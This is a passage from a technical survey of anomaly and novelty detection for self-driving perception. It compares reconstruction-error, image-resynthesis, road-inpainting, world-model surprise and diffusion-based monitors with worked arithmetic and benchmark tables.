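The ratio is a rule of thumb and is not derived from how fog affects squared error. Halving the contrast leaves the pixels with about half as many brightness levels, which lowers the standard entropy by about one bit. If the nuScenes baseline is in bits, a typical frame would go from 5.364 to 4.364, and the correction would be a factor of 1.23. But the part of the error that comes from lost detail falls to a quarter, so restoring it would take a factor of 4. The correction can change the result for frames near the threshold, but it cannot fully offset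 the effect of dense fog.

Entropy in this form also ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling a frame's pixels doesn't change its entropy, although the shuffled frame would be far harder to reconstruct. Compressed file size does depend on how the pixels are arranged.

### Gains and a failure

The correction made a large difference on small images. It raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.939 when KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, was the ordinary data and the simpler MNIST digits were the novel data.

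The results for driving were mixed. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor detected 95% of novel frames, then computed the F₁ score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate. Since R is fixed at 0.95, each F₁ score corresponds to one precision, listed in the last two columns.

| Test | F₁, original error | F₁, corrected error | Precision, original | Precision, corrected |
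|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, fog | 0.761 | 0.861 | 63% | 79% |
| Synthia, darkness | 0.690 | 0.810 | 54% | 71% |
| Synthia, fog | 0.689 | 0.682 | 54% | 53% |

These scores make the monitors look better than they are, because a monitor that raised alarms at random on 95% of frames would have an F₁ score of 0.655 if half the test frames were novel. Under the same assumption, the correction cut the false alarm rate for nuScenes fog from about 55% of ordinary frames to 26%, and for Synthia darkness from 80% to 40%. Both are large improvements, but false alarms are still too frequent for a car to act on either monitor frame by frame.

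For fog in Synthia, the correction made the result slightly worse. Synthia's simulated images are plainer than those in nuScenes, so the correction raises the error of a low-entropy frame by less. A frame with an entropy of 4.0 has its error multiplied by 1.16 in Synthia, compared with 1.34 in nuScenes. This cannot fully explain the result, because the result for darkness in Synthia improved considerably with the same baseline.

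The correction can also raise the scores of ordinary frames. A car waiting behind a white lorry or driving through a tunnel may record a low-entropy image in normal conditions. If such frames are common in the training data, the designer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, which reduces the benefit of the correction.

### Moving a monitor to another data set

Feng and colleagues also tested whether monitors trained on one data set still worked on the other. The tests included earlier VAE-based monitors that had performed well in the CARLA simulator. Six of the eight results for these earlier monitors had an AUROC of about 0.5 or below.

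With an AUROC below 0.5, the car would receive more alarms in normal driving than in the situations it needs to be warned about. Adjusting the threshold for the new data set would not help, because normal frames tended to have higher errors than novel ones. Differences between real and simulated images in detail, colour and lighting probably affected the errors more than the novelty did.

One monitor's AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 in the cross-dataset test. It applies a VAE to optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the image has moved between two consecutive frames. In a companion paper, *WiP Abstract*, Feng and Easwaran (2021) say this design is meant to detect unusual movements in driving video.

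Optical flow removes much of what differs between the data sets. When a car drives forward, the scene spreads outwards from a point ahead, and this pattern is similar in real and simulated scenes. A vehicle cutting across the road disturbs the pattern in both. The VAE does not reconstruct bricks, leaves or shadows from optical flow, so changes in the amount of such detail affect the score less.

The price is that the monitor answers a narrower question. A mattress lying on the carriageway moves through the image almost exactly as the road around it does, so it may produce no unusual flow. Fog can also weaken the flow estimate itself. Classical methods assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, which gives the equation

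Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical movement, Iₓ and Iᵧ are the changes in brightness across the image, and Iₜ is the change over time. In a featureless patch, all three brightness terms are close to zero and almost any movement satisfies the equation. Many methods then fill the gap with a smooth guess based on the surroundings, which a VAE could rebuild as easily as the blank patch.

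## Image resynthesis and small obstacles lost in the frame average

Unlike fog, which changes nearly every pixel of a frame, a piece of lost cargo changes only a few. Even if the autoencoder rebuilds the cargo badly, the error can disappear when the monitor averages it over the whole image.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Take an obstacle of 30 by 30 pixels in a frame of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, the size of a Cityscapes image. It covers 900 of about 2.1 million pixels, a share f of 0.043%. If its squared error is k = 100 times that of the background, it multiplies the frame score by

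1 + f × (k − 1) = 1 + 0.00043 × 99 ≈ 1.04

Reconstruction error varies far more than this 4% between ordinary frames. In the gamma distribution fitted to SelfOracle's errors, the standard deviation is about 26% of the mean, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is 70% above the mean. The obstacle would have to cover 0.7% of the image, a square about 120 pixels wide, to lift an average frame over that threshold.

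An object's image doubles in width each time the distance halves. An obstacle that is 30 pixels wide at 40 m is therefore 120 pixels wide at 10 m, and a car at 50 km/h covers those last 10 m in 0.7 seconds.

A hundredfold error is also a generous assumption. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, squared error cannot exceed 1, so the obstacle's error can be at most about 26 times a background error of 0.038. At that ratio, the frame score would rise by only about 1%.

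Many monitors also shrink the frame before reconstructing it. At 120 by 160 pixels, the obstacle is about 4 pixels high and 2 wide. It still fills the same share of the frame, but shrinking blends its edges and texture with the road, which probably makes the obstacle easier to reconstruct.

SMIRK avoided the dilution by scoring only the box around an object its detector had found. Another option is to keep an error map with a value for each pixel instead of averaging.

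### Generating the scene from its labels

An autoencoder's error map is little help if the autoencoder also rebuilds the obstacle. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) observed in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* that autoencoders tend to produce a lower-quality copy of the input whatever it shows. Their method replaces the autoencoder's code with semantic labels, which cannot describe an unknown object.

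A segmentation network labels the camera image, and a second network, pix2pixHD, generates a new street image from those labels alone. If the segmentation network has labelled a wooden box as road, the generated image shows empty road where the camera image shows the box.

Lis and colleagues trained a third network, the discrepancy network, to find the differences between the two images that matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because the labels contain no colours or textures, so a red car may come out blue and every building will have different windows. The discrepancy network extracts features from both images with a pretrained image classifier, measures how well they correlate at each point, and combines the result with the labels to give each pixel an anomaly score.

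The discrepancy network needs no real anomalies for training. Lis and colleagues started with correctly labelled Cityscapes images and, according to their conference poster, *Detecting the Unexpected*, gave half of the objects in an image a random wrong class. If they relabel a pedestrian as a traffic sign, for example, the generator draws something like a sign, and the discrepancy network learns to mark the pedestrian's outline. This imitates what happens when a segmentation network labels an unknown object as a known class.

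### Results on lost cargo and stray animals

Lis and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real images. Lost and Found shows small items, such as cargo and toys, lying on the street. Road Anomaly, which they compiled, has 60 web images of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other unexpected objects on or near roads.

One baseline was a 2015 autoencoder that rebuilds 8-by-8-pixel patches of road from 20 numbers. The other measured how much four separately trained copies of the segmentation network disagreed. The table gives the AUROC values from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, which are calculated over single pixels, not whole frames.

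| Method | Lost and Found, whole image | Lost and Found, road only | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resynthesis, full method | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Without the generated image | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Without the labels | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Autoencoder for road patches | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement among four copies | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Resynthesis did best on all three tests. The autoencoder was nearly useless on Road Anomaly, where many road surfaces look different from those in Cityscapes, but it is a very small network, and a larger one might do better.

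The second row gives weaker support for resynthesis. On whole Lost and Found images, a discrepancy network that received the labels but no generated image reached an AUROC of 0.79, only 0.03 below the full method. The supplement to *Detecting the Unexpected* (2019) also reports results for the discrepancy network trained on real labelled obstacles. The AUROC rose to 0.94 for the full method, 0.93 without the generated image and 0.96 without the labels. The artificial training errors therefore seem to have limited the method more than any lack of information in its inputs.

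Lis and colleagues concede that the method still produces false positives, which would be a distraction in a real vehicle. Some are unexpected objects that the data set does not count as obstacles, such as a rubbish bin beside the road. Others are known things that look unusual, including a fence and a dark sky. The method can also miss an obstacle that resembles a known class. In one image, the segmentation network labelled an animal as a person and the discrepancy network did not flag it, although the vehicle would still have detected that something was there.

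*This is not what I imagined* (Haldimann, Blum and colleagues, 2019), an earlier attempt at ETH Zurich, also generated images from predicted labels and trained a network to compare them with the originals. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.55, against 0.73 for a simple measure of the segmentation network's uncertainty. The results depended heavily on the comparison step, in which slight differences in brightness between the two images always triggered a detection. The image generator's training had not converged either. The test also counted ordinary labelling errors as targets, which favoured the uncertainty measure.

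### Precision across the whole image

AUROC makes these detectors look better than they are because ordinary pixels vastly outnumber obstacle pixels. In the frame with the 900-pixel obstacle, a detector that flags the whole obstacle and 1% of the other pixels has about 21,000 false positives, so only 4% of the pixels it flags belong to the obstacle.

Later studies therefore use average precision (AP), the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of obstacle pixels found. AP is 100% if every obstacle pixel scores higher than every ordinary one, while random scores give an AP equal to the obstacles' share of the pixels. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

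In *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), Di Biase, Blum and colleagues rebuilt the EPFL method with better segmentation and image-generation networks. Their version had an AUROC of 0.93 on whole Lost and Found images. On the 275 Lost and Found test images in Fishyscapes, a public benchmark for road anomalies, its AP was 5.7% and its FPR95 was 48%.

Their own method, SynBoost, adds measures of uncertainty, because a segmentation network can respond to an unknown object in three ways:

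- It may give the whole object one wrong class. The generated image then shows the wrong thing, and resynthesis works.
- It may merge the object with the road. The generated image shows empty road, and resynthesis works again, although the network's uncertainty is low.
- It may cover the object with a patchwork of classes. The generator turns this into a blur that is hard to compare with the original, but the uncertainty is high.

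One of SynBoost's uncertainty measures is 1 − p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. It is 0.95 when these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, and 0.03 when they are 0.98 and 0.01. The comparison network receives a map of this measure along with two other maps.

SynBoost raised the AP on the Fishyscapes test images from 5.7% to 43.2% and lowered FPR95 to 15.8%. Much of the gain came from new training examples, which were objects that Cityscapes labels as "void" because they fit none of its classes. On validation images, these examples alone raised the AP from 15% to 39%, and adding the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. Di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that by using these examples, SynBoost loses the advantage of training without any unknown objects.

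An FPR95 of 15.8% is still far too high for an alarm, because it means about 330,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a full-size frame. SynBoost also has trouble with obstacles that cover only a few pixels. It took 1.5 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card. A lighter version took 0.175 seconds, but AP on the validation images fell from 55% to 36%.

### Looking only at the road

Buildings, trees and parked bicycles can cause many false positives, but few of these objects are in the car's way. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, counted only pixels on the road. When only these pixels counted, the 2019 resynthesis method had an AP of 67.0% on the Fishyscapes test images, compared with 5.7% over the whole image. The two tests may have used different implementations, but the gap is so large that most of the false positives were probably off the road.

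The 2020 method also replaces resynthesis with inpainting, in which a network fills a hole in an image using the surroundings. It removes a square of road 200 pixels wide and fills it in from a surrounding area 400 pixels wide. If the square contained an obstacle, the filled-in version usually shows plain road. The squares overlap by 70%, so the network fills in most road pixels around eleven times. The method averages these results, giving more weight to squares centred near the pixel. A discrepancy network then compares the filled-in road with the original.

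To train this network, Lis and colleagues cut people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road as small obstacles. They also blurred the images and added noise so the network would not react to every rough patch of tarmac.

The team recorded a new test set, Road Obstacles, with a wider range of road surfaces. The table shows the average precision (AP) for the full method and for versions with one part changed. All of these used a segmentation network to locate the road.

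| Version | Road Obstacles, daylight | Fishyscapes test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| Two copies of the original, no inpainting | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| Image generated from labels, no inpainting | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Inpainting with plain pixel differences | 15.3% | 23.1% |

Most of the performance comes from the trained comparison network. When it received two copies of the camera image and had nothing to compare, it lost only two to three percentage points, so it had evidently learned to recognise objects on a road surface. It did worse with an image generated from labels than with no reconstruction, because the generator draws road that resembles the training data even if the real surface looks different. Plain pixel differences, the closest equivalent to reconstruction error, did very badly.

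The method had an AP of 55.3% on 55 frames recorded in snowfall, compared with 19.2% for resynthesis, the next best method. It is therefore more robust than its competitors, although snow degrades its performance.

Restricting the search to the road creates a new way to miss obstacles. On the Fishyscapes test images, the FPR95 was 1.0% when the method was given the true road area but 99.1% when it relied on the segmentation network. In some images, that network left the obstacle outside the predicted road, so no useful threshold could reach 95% detection. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe because the car drives only where it has recognised road. That holds as long as the route planner treats everything else as blocked.

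JSR-Net keeps the reconstruction but changes what the network learns to rebuild. Vojir, Sipka and colleagues (2021), in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling*, attached a decoder to an existing segmentation network and trained it to rebuild the road well and everything else badly. If e is the error at a pixel, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for none, the training minimises

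average over road of max(0, e − 0.001) + average elsewhere of max(0, 0.999 − e)

(The printed formula has the structural similarity index in place of e, which would reward the opposite behaviour. The accompanying text makes clear that the index stands for an error.)

The second term adds the penalty that ordinary autoencoder training lacks. The training images also contain random shapes on the road, some cut from other parts of the scene and some filled with a single colour. A small final network combines the error map with the segmentation network's class scores. The table shows AP and FPR95, again for road pixels only.

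| Method | Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | Road Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for road patches | 13.1% / 85.3% | 47.7% / 91.3% | 17.7% / 87.2% |
| Resynthesis (2019) | 62.9% / 43.1% | 76.4% / 48.1% | 59.2% / 5.5% |
| JSR-Net | 78.0% / 4.1% | 94.4% / 9.2% | 84.0% / 0.4% |

JSR-Net scores far higher than the other two and about the same as the erasing method on Road Obstacles. Its reconstruction does contribute to detection. Averaged over four test sets, a variant of JSR-Net with a less accurate segmentation network had an AP of 82.9%, compared with 62.2% for its error map alone and 31.9% for the segmentation network alone. The artificial obstacles matter just as much, since the AP fell to 60.9% without them. Using squared error instead of structural similarity lowered the AP to 69.5%.

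Most of the remaining false positives are on thin structures, such as long cracks and lane markings. Dirty windscreens also reduce accuracy. *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) describes a later method, which adds the assumption that an anomaly looks different from the ordinary things in the same image.

### Against methods that do not reconstruct

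A segmentation network's own outputs can also reveal unknown objects, and using them costs much less time. Before it computes probabilities, the network gives each class a raw score, called a logit. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, take the highest logit L at each pixel and compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for training pixels assigned to the same class:

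S = (L − μ) / σ

A low S means the network is less sure than usual about that class. On the Fishyscapes test images, Jung and colleagues' method had an AP of 31.1%. SynBoost was more accurate, at 43.2%, but Jung and colleagues' method added only 14 milliseconds to the 61 that segmentation took. SynthCP, another method that generates images from labels, took 147 milliseconds in total on the same hardware.

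By 2022, Bogdoll and colleagues had ranked NFlowJS, which trains on artificially generated anomalies, as the best camera-based detector. Methods without reconstruction also do better in recent comparisons. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compiles results for SynBoost and many such methods. The table lists AP and FPR95 for some of them. The SMIYC (Segment Me If You Can) benchmark has separate parts for varied anomalies and small road obstacles.

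| Method | Fishyscapes, Lost and Found | SMIYC, anomalies | SMIYC, obstacles | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | 60.6% / 31.0% | 68.8% / 30.9% | 81.4% / 2.8% | 41.8% / 59.7% |
| Standardized max logits | 36.6% / 14.5% | 21.7% / 84.1% | 18.6% / 91.3% | 25.8% / 49.7% |
| Maskomaly | 17.2% / 35.7% | 94.1% / 2.8% | 88.5% / 2.8% | 73.2% / 28.9% |
| RPL+CoroCL | 70.6% / 2.5% | 88.6% / 7.2% | 96.9% / 0.1% | 71.6% / 17.7% |
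| Yan and Elger | 75.0% / 11.2% | 92.9% / 2.9% | 93.2% / 0.4% | 75.6% / 28.9% |

RPL+CoroCL trains an additional network on images with objects pasted in from other data sets. Maskomaly needs no further training and looks for regions that a segmentation network, Mask2Former, cannot confidently assign to any class. Yan and Elger build on Maskomaly by searching for gaps in the predicted road surface, then using CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to check whether each gap contains something ordinary such as a car.

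The reconstruction-based SynBoost has a higher AP than the standardized logits on all four sets, but RPL+CoroCL and Yan and Elger's method are clearly ahead of it on all of them. Part of their lead may come from newer segmentation networks, since SynBoost dates from 2021 and improved markedly when Di Biase and colleagues gave it better components. The test sets are also small, with only 10 and 30 validation images for the two parts of SMIYC.

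Yan and Elger also list the 2019 resynthesis method with an AP of 76.4% on Road Anomaly, well above SynBoost's, but this AP and the method's FPR95 are not comparable with the other results. Both match the figures in the JSR-Net paper, which counted only road pixels.

### From an error map to a frame alarm

A vehicle has to decide whether to respond to a frame, so it must still reduce the map to one number. The table shows how the 900-pixel obstacle would change five frame scores. The assumed errors are an average of 1 for ordinary pixels, an average of 10 for the worst 1% of them, and 100 for each obstacle pixel. The road fills 30% of the frame and also has an average error of 1.

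| Frame score | Effect of the obstacle | Likely cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | Rises by 4% | A scene that is hard to rebuild throughout |
| Mean of road pixels | Rises by 14% | An unfamiliar road surface |
| Mean of the worst 1% of pixels | Rises by about 40% | More railings or foliage than usual |
| Maximum | Rises to 100, unless an ordinary pixel is already that high | One badly rebuilt pixel |
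| Largest connected region above a pixel threshold | Reaches 900 pixels | Lane markings, long cracks |

The maximum pixel error is the score most sensitive to small obstacles and most prone to false alarms. If the errors of the 2.1 million pixels were independent, a false alarm rate of 1% per frame would allow only about one ordinary pixel in 200 million to exceed the threshold. Neighbouring errors are correlated, so the actual requirement is less strict, but a glint on a wet kerb could still trigger a false alarm and stop the car.

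Averaging the worst 1% of pixels is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. The 99th percentile itself would not work as the score, because an obstacle that covers 0.043% of the frame barely moves it. The obstacle alone could determine the score only if the percentile were about 99.96 or higher. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how small an obstacle the monitor should catch.

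Scoring the largest connected region ignores isolated bad pixels, however high their errors. But the score depends on the obstacle showing up as one piece, and the autoencoder for road patches marked only the obstacles' edges. *OoDDINO* (2025) describes the same problem for pixel-wise detectors generally. A single threshold for the whole image either causes false positives in the background or misses parts of the object, so OoDDINO sets separate thresholds for foreground and background.

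Smoothing the map before applying a threshold also suppresses isolated pixels. Jung and colleagues used it to raise their method's AP from 27.6% to 36.0% on the Fishyscapes validation images, but they warn that it might remove obstacles as small as the noise. Postprocessing also helped the method in *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (2020), which was only comparable with earlier methods beforehand but outperformed them on Lost and Found afterward.

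Of the five frame scores, the mean of all pixels has been tested the most, in SelfOracle and the other whole-frame monitors. The road studies support ignoring everything off the road, but they evaluate individual pixels, not frame alarms. Even for pixels, the restriction does not help every detector. In the 2019 tests, it raised the AUROC of resynthesis from 0.82 to 0.93 but lowered that of disagreement among the four copies from 0.67 to 0.57.

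Pixel results are also a poor guide to how often a car would brake for nothing. Even JSR-Net's low FPR95 of 0.4% on Road Obstacles amounts to about 2,500 false pixels per frame on average, if the road fills 30% of a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. False alarms will be rare if nearly all of these pixels are in a few difficult frames, but if every frame contains a falsely flagged stretch of lane marking, a monitor that uses the maximum pixel score will raise an alarm on every frame. A developer has to count alarms per hour on recordings of ordinary driving to tell which is the case.

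## World models and diffusion models as learned priors

Most of the monitors described so far reconstruct each frame from its own pixels. A car sliding sideways across a junction can therefore get a low novelty score if each frame looks ordinary on its own. A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions, so a monitor can compare its prediction with what the camera recorded.

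Prediction also limits what the network can copy. An autoencoder receives an unknown obstacle as part of its input and may rebuild it well. A world model predicts each frame from earlier ones, so the first frame that contains the obstacle should produce a large error. By the next frame, the obstacle is in the model's input, and the model may predict it accurately. Prediction error is therefore likely to be highest when something changes, and it may fade while the hazard is still there.

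Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, outlined how the parts of a world model could serve as anomaly detectors. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, then tested the idea on robots. They used DreamerV3, which trains a world model and a control policy together. At every step t, the world model predicts the next n = 16 observations. Once those steps have passed, the monitor computes

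error = (1/n) × Σ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

where x̂ is the prediction, x is the observation and i runs from 1 to n. When the researchers hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error showed a clear peak and then returned to its earlier level.

Thresholds are hard to set because the error can also rise during normal operation. In a simulated robot arm, tripling the gear ratio of the elbow to imitate a defect raised the error from about 0.4 to 1.0. But the error had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball, so any fixed threshold that caught the defect would also have raised a false alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same problem in real traffic data, where the errors of networks that predict road users' paths alternate between low and high levels. Its proposed monitor adjusts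 the threshold to the current level.

Domberg and Schildbach warn against treating the error as a direct measure of safety. They suggest that an unexpected sideways movement of a car should count for more than an unexpected change in speed, which is easier to correct.

### Surprise inside the model

DreamerV3 makes its predictions in latent space, so a monitor can measure the gap there without generating an image. The network summarises past observations and actions in a history hₜ. From the history alone, it outputs p(zₜ|hₜ), a distribution over codes for the frame about to arrive. When the frame xₜ arrives, the network outputs a second distribution, q(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ), that takes it into account. Surprise is the divergence between them:

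surprise = KL(q(zₜ|hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ|hₜ))

A VAE's divergence has the same form but uses a fixed prior, whereas here the prior changes with every frame.

Suppose the code can take only two values, "lane clear" and "lane blocked", and the history gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new frame changes these to 0.95 and 0.05, the surprise is about 0.02. If it reverses them to 0.1 and 0.9, the surprise is 1.76. An object that the code cannot represent may leave the probabilities unchanged and cause no surprise.

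Surprise normally needs a threshold too, but Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derive one from the model itself. They raise an alarm when

KL(q ‖ p(z|h)) > KL(q ‖ p(z|h₀)) − KL(q ‖ p(z|h₀, x))

where h₀ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the current frame would help a model with no memory. If the three divergences are 2, 12 and 5, the limit is 7 and there is no alarm. An unfamiliar frame might change them to 9, 13 and 8. Surprise is then 9, the limit has fallen to 5, and the monitor raises an alarm. The tests used simple games and simulated robots, not vehicles.

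### Switching off a corrupted sensor

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applies surprise to simulated driving. It uses surprise to keep bad data away from the driving policy instead of to warn a driver. If some of the car's sensors fail, the method finds the combination of sensors with the lowest surprise and drives with that.

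The car in CARLA has seven inputs: a camera, lidar, a collision detector and four top-down maps. Trying every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 runs of the model per step. The method instead computes the surprise for each input alone, ranks the inputs, and blanks out the most surprising one, then the two most surprising, and so on. This takes at most 14 runs. Because missing inputs are also surprising, the method randomly blanks out inputs during training too.

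They injected four corruptions in this CARLA test:

- Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel at random, as in low light.
- Glare, which whitens the whole frame.
- Jitter, which shifts brightness or contrast at random.
- Latency, which repeats old frames, as a frozen sensor would.

In each test, the car handled a stop sign, a right turn or a four-lane road while up to five inputs failed at once. The tests were closed-loop, so a bad decision affected what the car encountered next. An ordinary DreamerV3 agent's score often fell to near zero or below as more inputs failed. The agent that dropped surprising inputs kept the highest scores, with only mild losses in most cases. Under Gaussian noise, it roughly matched an agent trained on that noise. Latency reduced every agent's score.

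In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with penalties for unsafe contact, the agents had three overlapping camera views. Dropping surprising views again gave the best scores under noise, jitter, glare and partial occlusion of the frame, with a competitive balance between task score and safety penalties. The CARLA results include the agent's reward but not how often it crashed.

At least one input was always intact. In CARLA, that input could be a top-down map of the road and surrounding vehicles, which the simulator draws from its own data. A real car would have to build this map from the sensors that might be failing.

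A larger concern is that a real hazard may also cause surprise. If a child runs into the road and only the camera detects the child at first, the camera may become the most surprising input and the method may switch it off. SMIRK made a similar mistake when it rejected the construction worker. The driving tests used corrupted sensors, so they do not show how the method handles a real event that only one sensor detects.

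### Driving on predictions

For cars with a single camera, which cannot switch to another sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues return to reconstruction error. The world model's VAE rebuilds each frame without using the history, and the method rejects the frame if its mean absolute error is more than five standard deviations from the average in normal driving. If the errors were normally distributed, only about one ordinary frame in 3.5 million would lie that far above the average. If they followed the skewed gamma curve fitted to SelfOracle's errors, about one in 14,000 would, or eight an hour at 30 frames a second.

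After rejecting a frame, the car drives on the world model's prediction until the camera delivers an acceptable frame. On the four-lane road, this method scored higher than the unmodified agent, a simple noise filter and a world model designed to ignore noise, under all five corruptions tested. Increasing the share of corrupted frames generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger.

The researchers also tried rejecting frames based on surprise and, separately, using an image classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise. The table gives the average driving scores on the four-lane road with three-quarters of the frames corrupted. Chromatic aberration shifts the colour channels slightly apart, as a poor lens does.

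| Frames rejected by | Gaussian noise | Occlusion | Chromatic aberration | Jitter | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 572 | 484 | −188 | −466 | −578 |
| Surprise | 242 | 276 | 106 | 72 | 100 |

The classifier was much better on the noise it was trained on and on occlusion, but it failed on the other three corruptions. Surprise scored lower but stayed positive on every corruption, which matters more when the type of corruption isn't known in advance. The standard deviations are large, from 131 to 634, so small differences mean little.

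A vehicle can drive safely on predictions only briefly, because the predicted scene drifts away from the real one and cannot include a pedestrian who steps out after the last accepted frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using that time for a cautious response such as pulling over.

The method was also tested on Cosmos, NVIDIA's diffusion-based world model, but only with a video of a robot arm pouring a drink. With three-quarters of the input corrupted, rejecting bad frames raised a quality score for the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. This supports using the method with diffusion models, but the test did not measure how such a model would drive.

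### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model can also score a single frame. The monitor mixes the frame x with random noise ε, lets the model D estimate the clean frame, and compares the estimate with the original:

score = average of ‖D(αx + βε) − x‖²

Here α and β set the amounts of image and noise. Like an autoencoder's narrow code, the noise destroys information that the model must then fill in from its training. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, the model is meant to turn an abnormal input into a normal version of it, which leaves a large difference between the two.

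*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that novel inputs can instead have lower errors than ordinary ones. In one example, ordinary data lie on two parallel sheets and novel data lie halfway between them. In the simplest version, every ordinary input is either −1 or 1, and the novel input is 0. If the noise has standard deviation s, the best possible denoiser for the ordinary data turns a noisy value y into tanh(y/s²). The table shows the denoiser's average squared error and its sensitivity, or how much its output changes when the noisy input changes slightly.

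| Noise | Error, ordinary | Error, novel | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

Heavy noise hides whether the input was −1 or 1, so the denoiser tends to return a value near 0, which is nearly correct for the novel input but wrong for both ordinary ones. With light noise, the novel input again has the larger error. Sensitivity is higher for the novel input in both rows, because a small change in the input can shift the estimate towards either ordinary value.

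Javid and colleagues divide the error gap between novel and ordinary data into two parts. The first is how much harder the novel data are to denoise, even for a model trained on them. The second is the extra error from using a model trained on the wrong data, which is never negative. In the top row, a model trained on the novel input would always return 0 and make no error, so the first part is 0 − 0.79. The second is 0.17, and the gap is −0.62. When they used small photographs as ordinary data and house numbers as novel data, the second part offset only 18% to 51% of the first, so the house numbers had lower errors. Even a perfectly trained denoiser can have this bias towards simple images.

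Their detector, DUO, therefore combines reconstruction error with a second score, sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, it perturbs the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how strongly the activations in one of the network's intermediate layers change. It then standardises both scores on ordinary images and takes a weighted average. The designers choose the layer by testing how well it distinguishes ordinary images from rotated and flipped copies, so they need no novel images.

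Over 12 pairings of four image collections, DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best earlier method, and 0.817 for DDPM-OOD, a diffusion method based on reconstruction. But DUO did barely better than chance on one pairing, with an AUROC of 0.544 when CIFAR-100 photographs were the ordinary data and celebrity faces were the novel data.

The image benchmarks contain small photographs, house numbers, faces, animals, textures and microscope images, but no driving data. Such collections usually differ from one another far more than a clear road differs from one with a mattress on it. DUO also takes 0.28 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and a camera running at 30 frames a second records eight frames in that time.

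### Colour changes and impossible events

A monitor based on prediction error is useful only if the error responds to what the monitor is meant to detect. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests this with several video world models that predict features instead of pixels, including Meta's V-JEPA 2.

One test of V-JEPA 2 used rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball stopped at platform height in half the clips and kept falling in the other half. Only stopping is physically possible at the platform, and only falling is possible at the opening. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both settings, so a ball that passed through the solid platform scored as less surprising than one that landed on it.

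A threshold fitted on separate clips flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ordinary landing on the platform. Its accuracy, averaged over possible and impossible events, was 54%, barely better than guessing.

Changing an object's colour also raised the error in three models that predict the result of an action, although the object's movement stayed the same. In one of them, DINO-WM, the increase was about 16 times as large as when the model was given the wrong action, even though the two changes altered the pixels by a similar amount. But in a version of V-JEPA 2, changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it.

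On a vehicle, orange street lighting or an unusually painted lorry might therefore raise the score more than a car moving dangerously. With another model, the same lighting might hide the danger. A threshold set on one route in daylight might not work at dusk. Developers would have to test harmless changes in colour and light separately from real hazards. The higher error for repeated frames could help detect a frozen camera, which the Vanderbilt detector handled poorly. But in this test the network processed each clip as a whole, so a monitor that predicts only from past frames might behave differently.

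Averaging over the whole frame causes further errors, as it does with reconstruction. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared possible and impossible versions of 150 short scenes. They counted a comparison as correct if the impossible version had the higher error, first over the whole frame and then only where the violation was visible. For one partly trained V-JEPA model, the two methods disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). Only the local comparison was correct on 24 of these, and only the whole-frame comparison was correct on the other 19. Both methods were correct on fewer than half of all pairs, so measuring error in the right place does not help much if the model's predictions are poor. The local comparison also requires knowing where the violation is, which a vehicle would not know in advance.

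### Tests on real driving video

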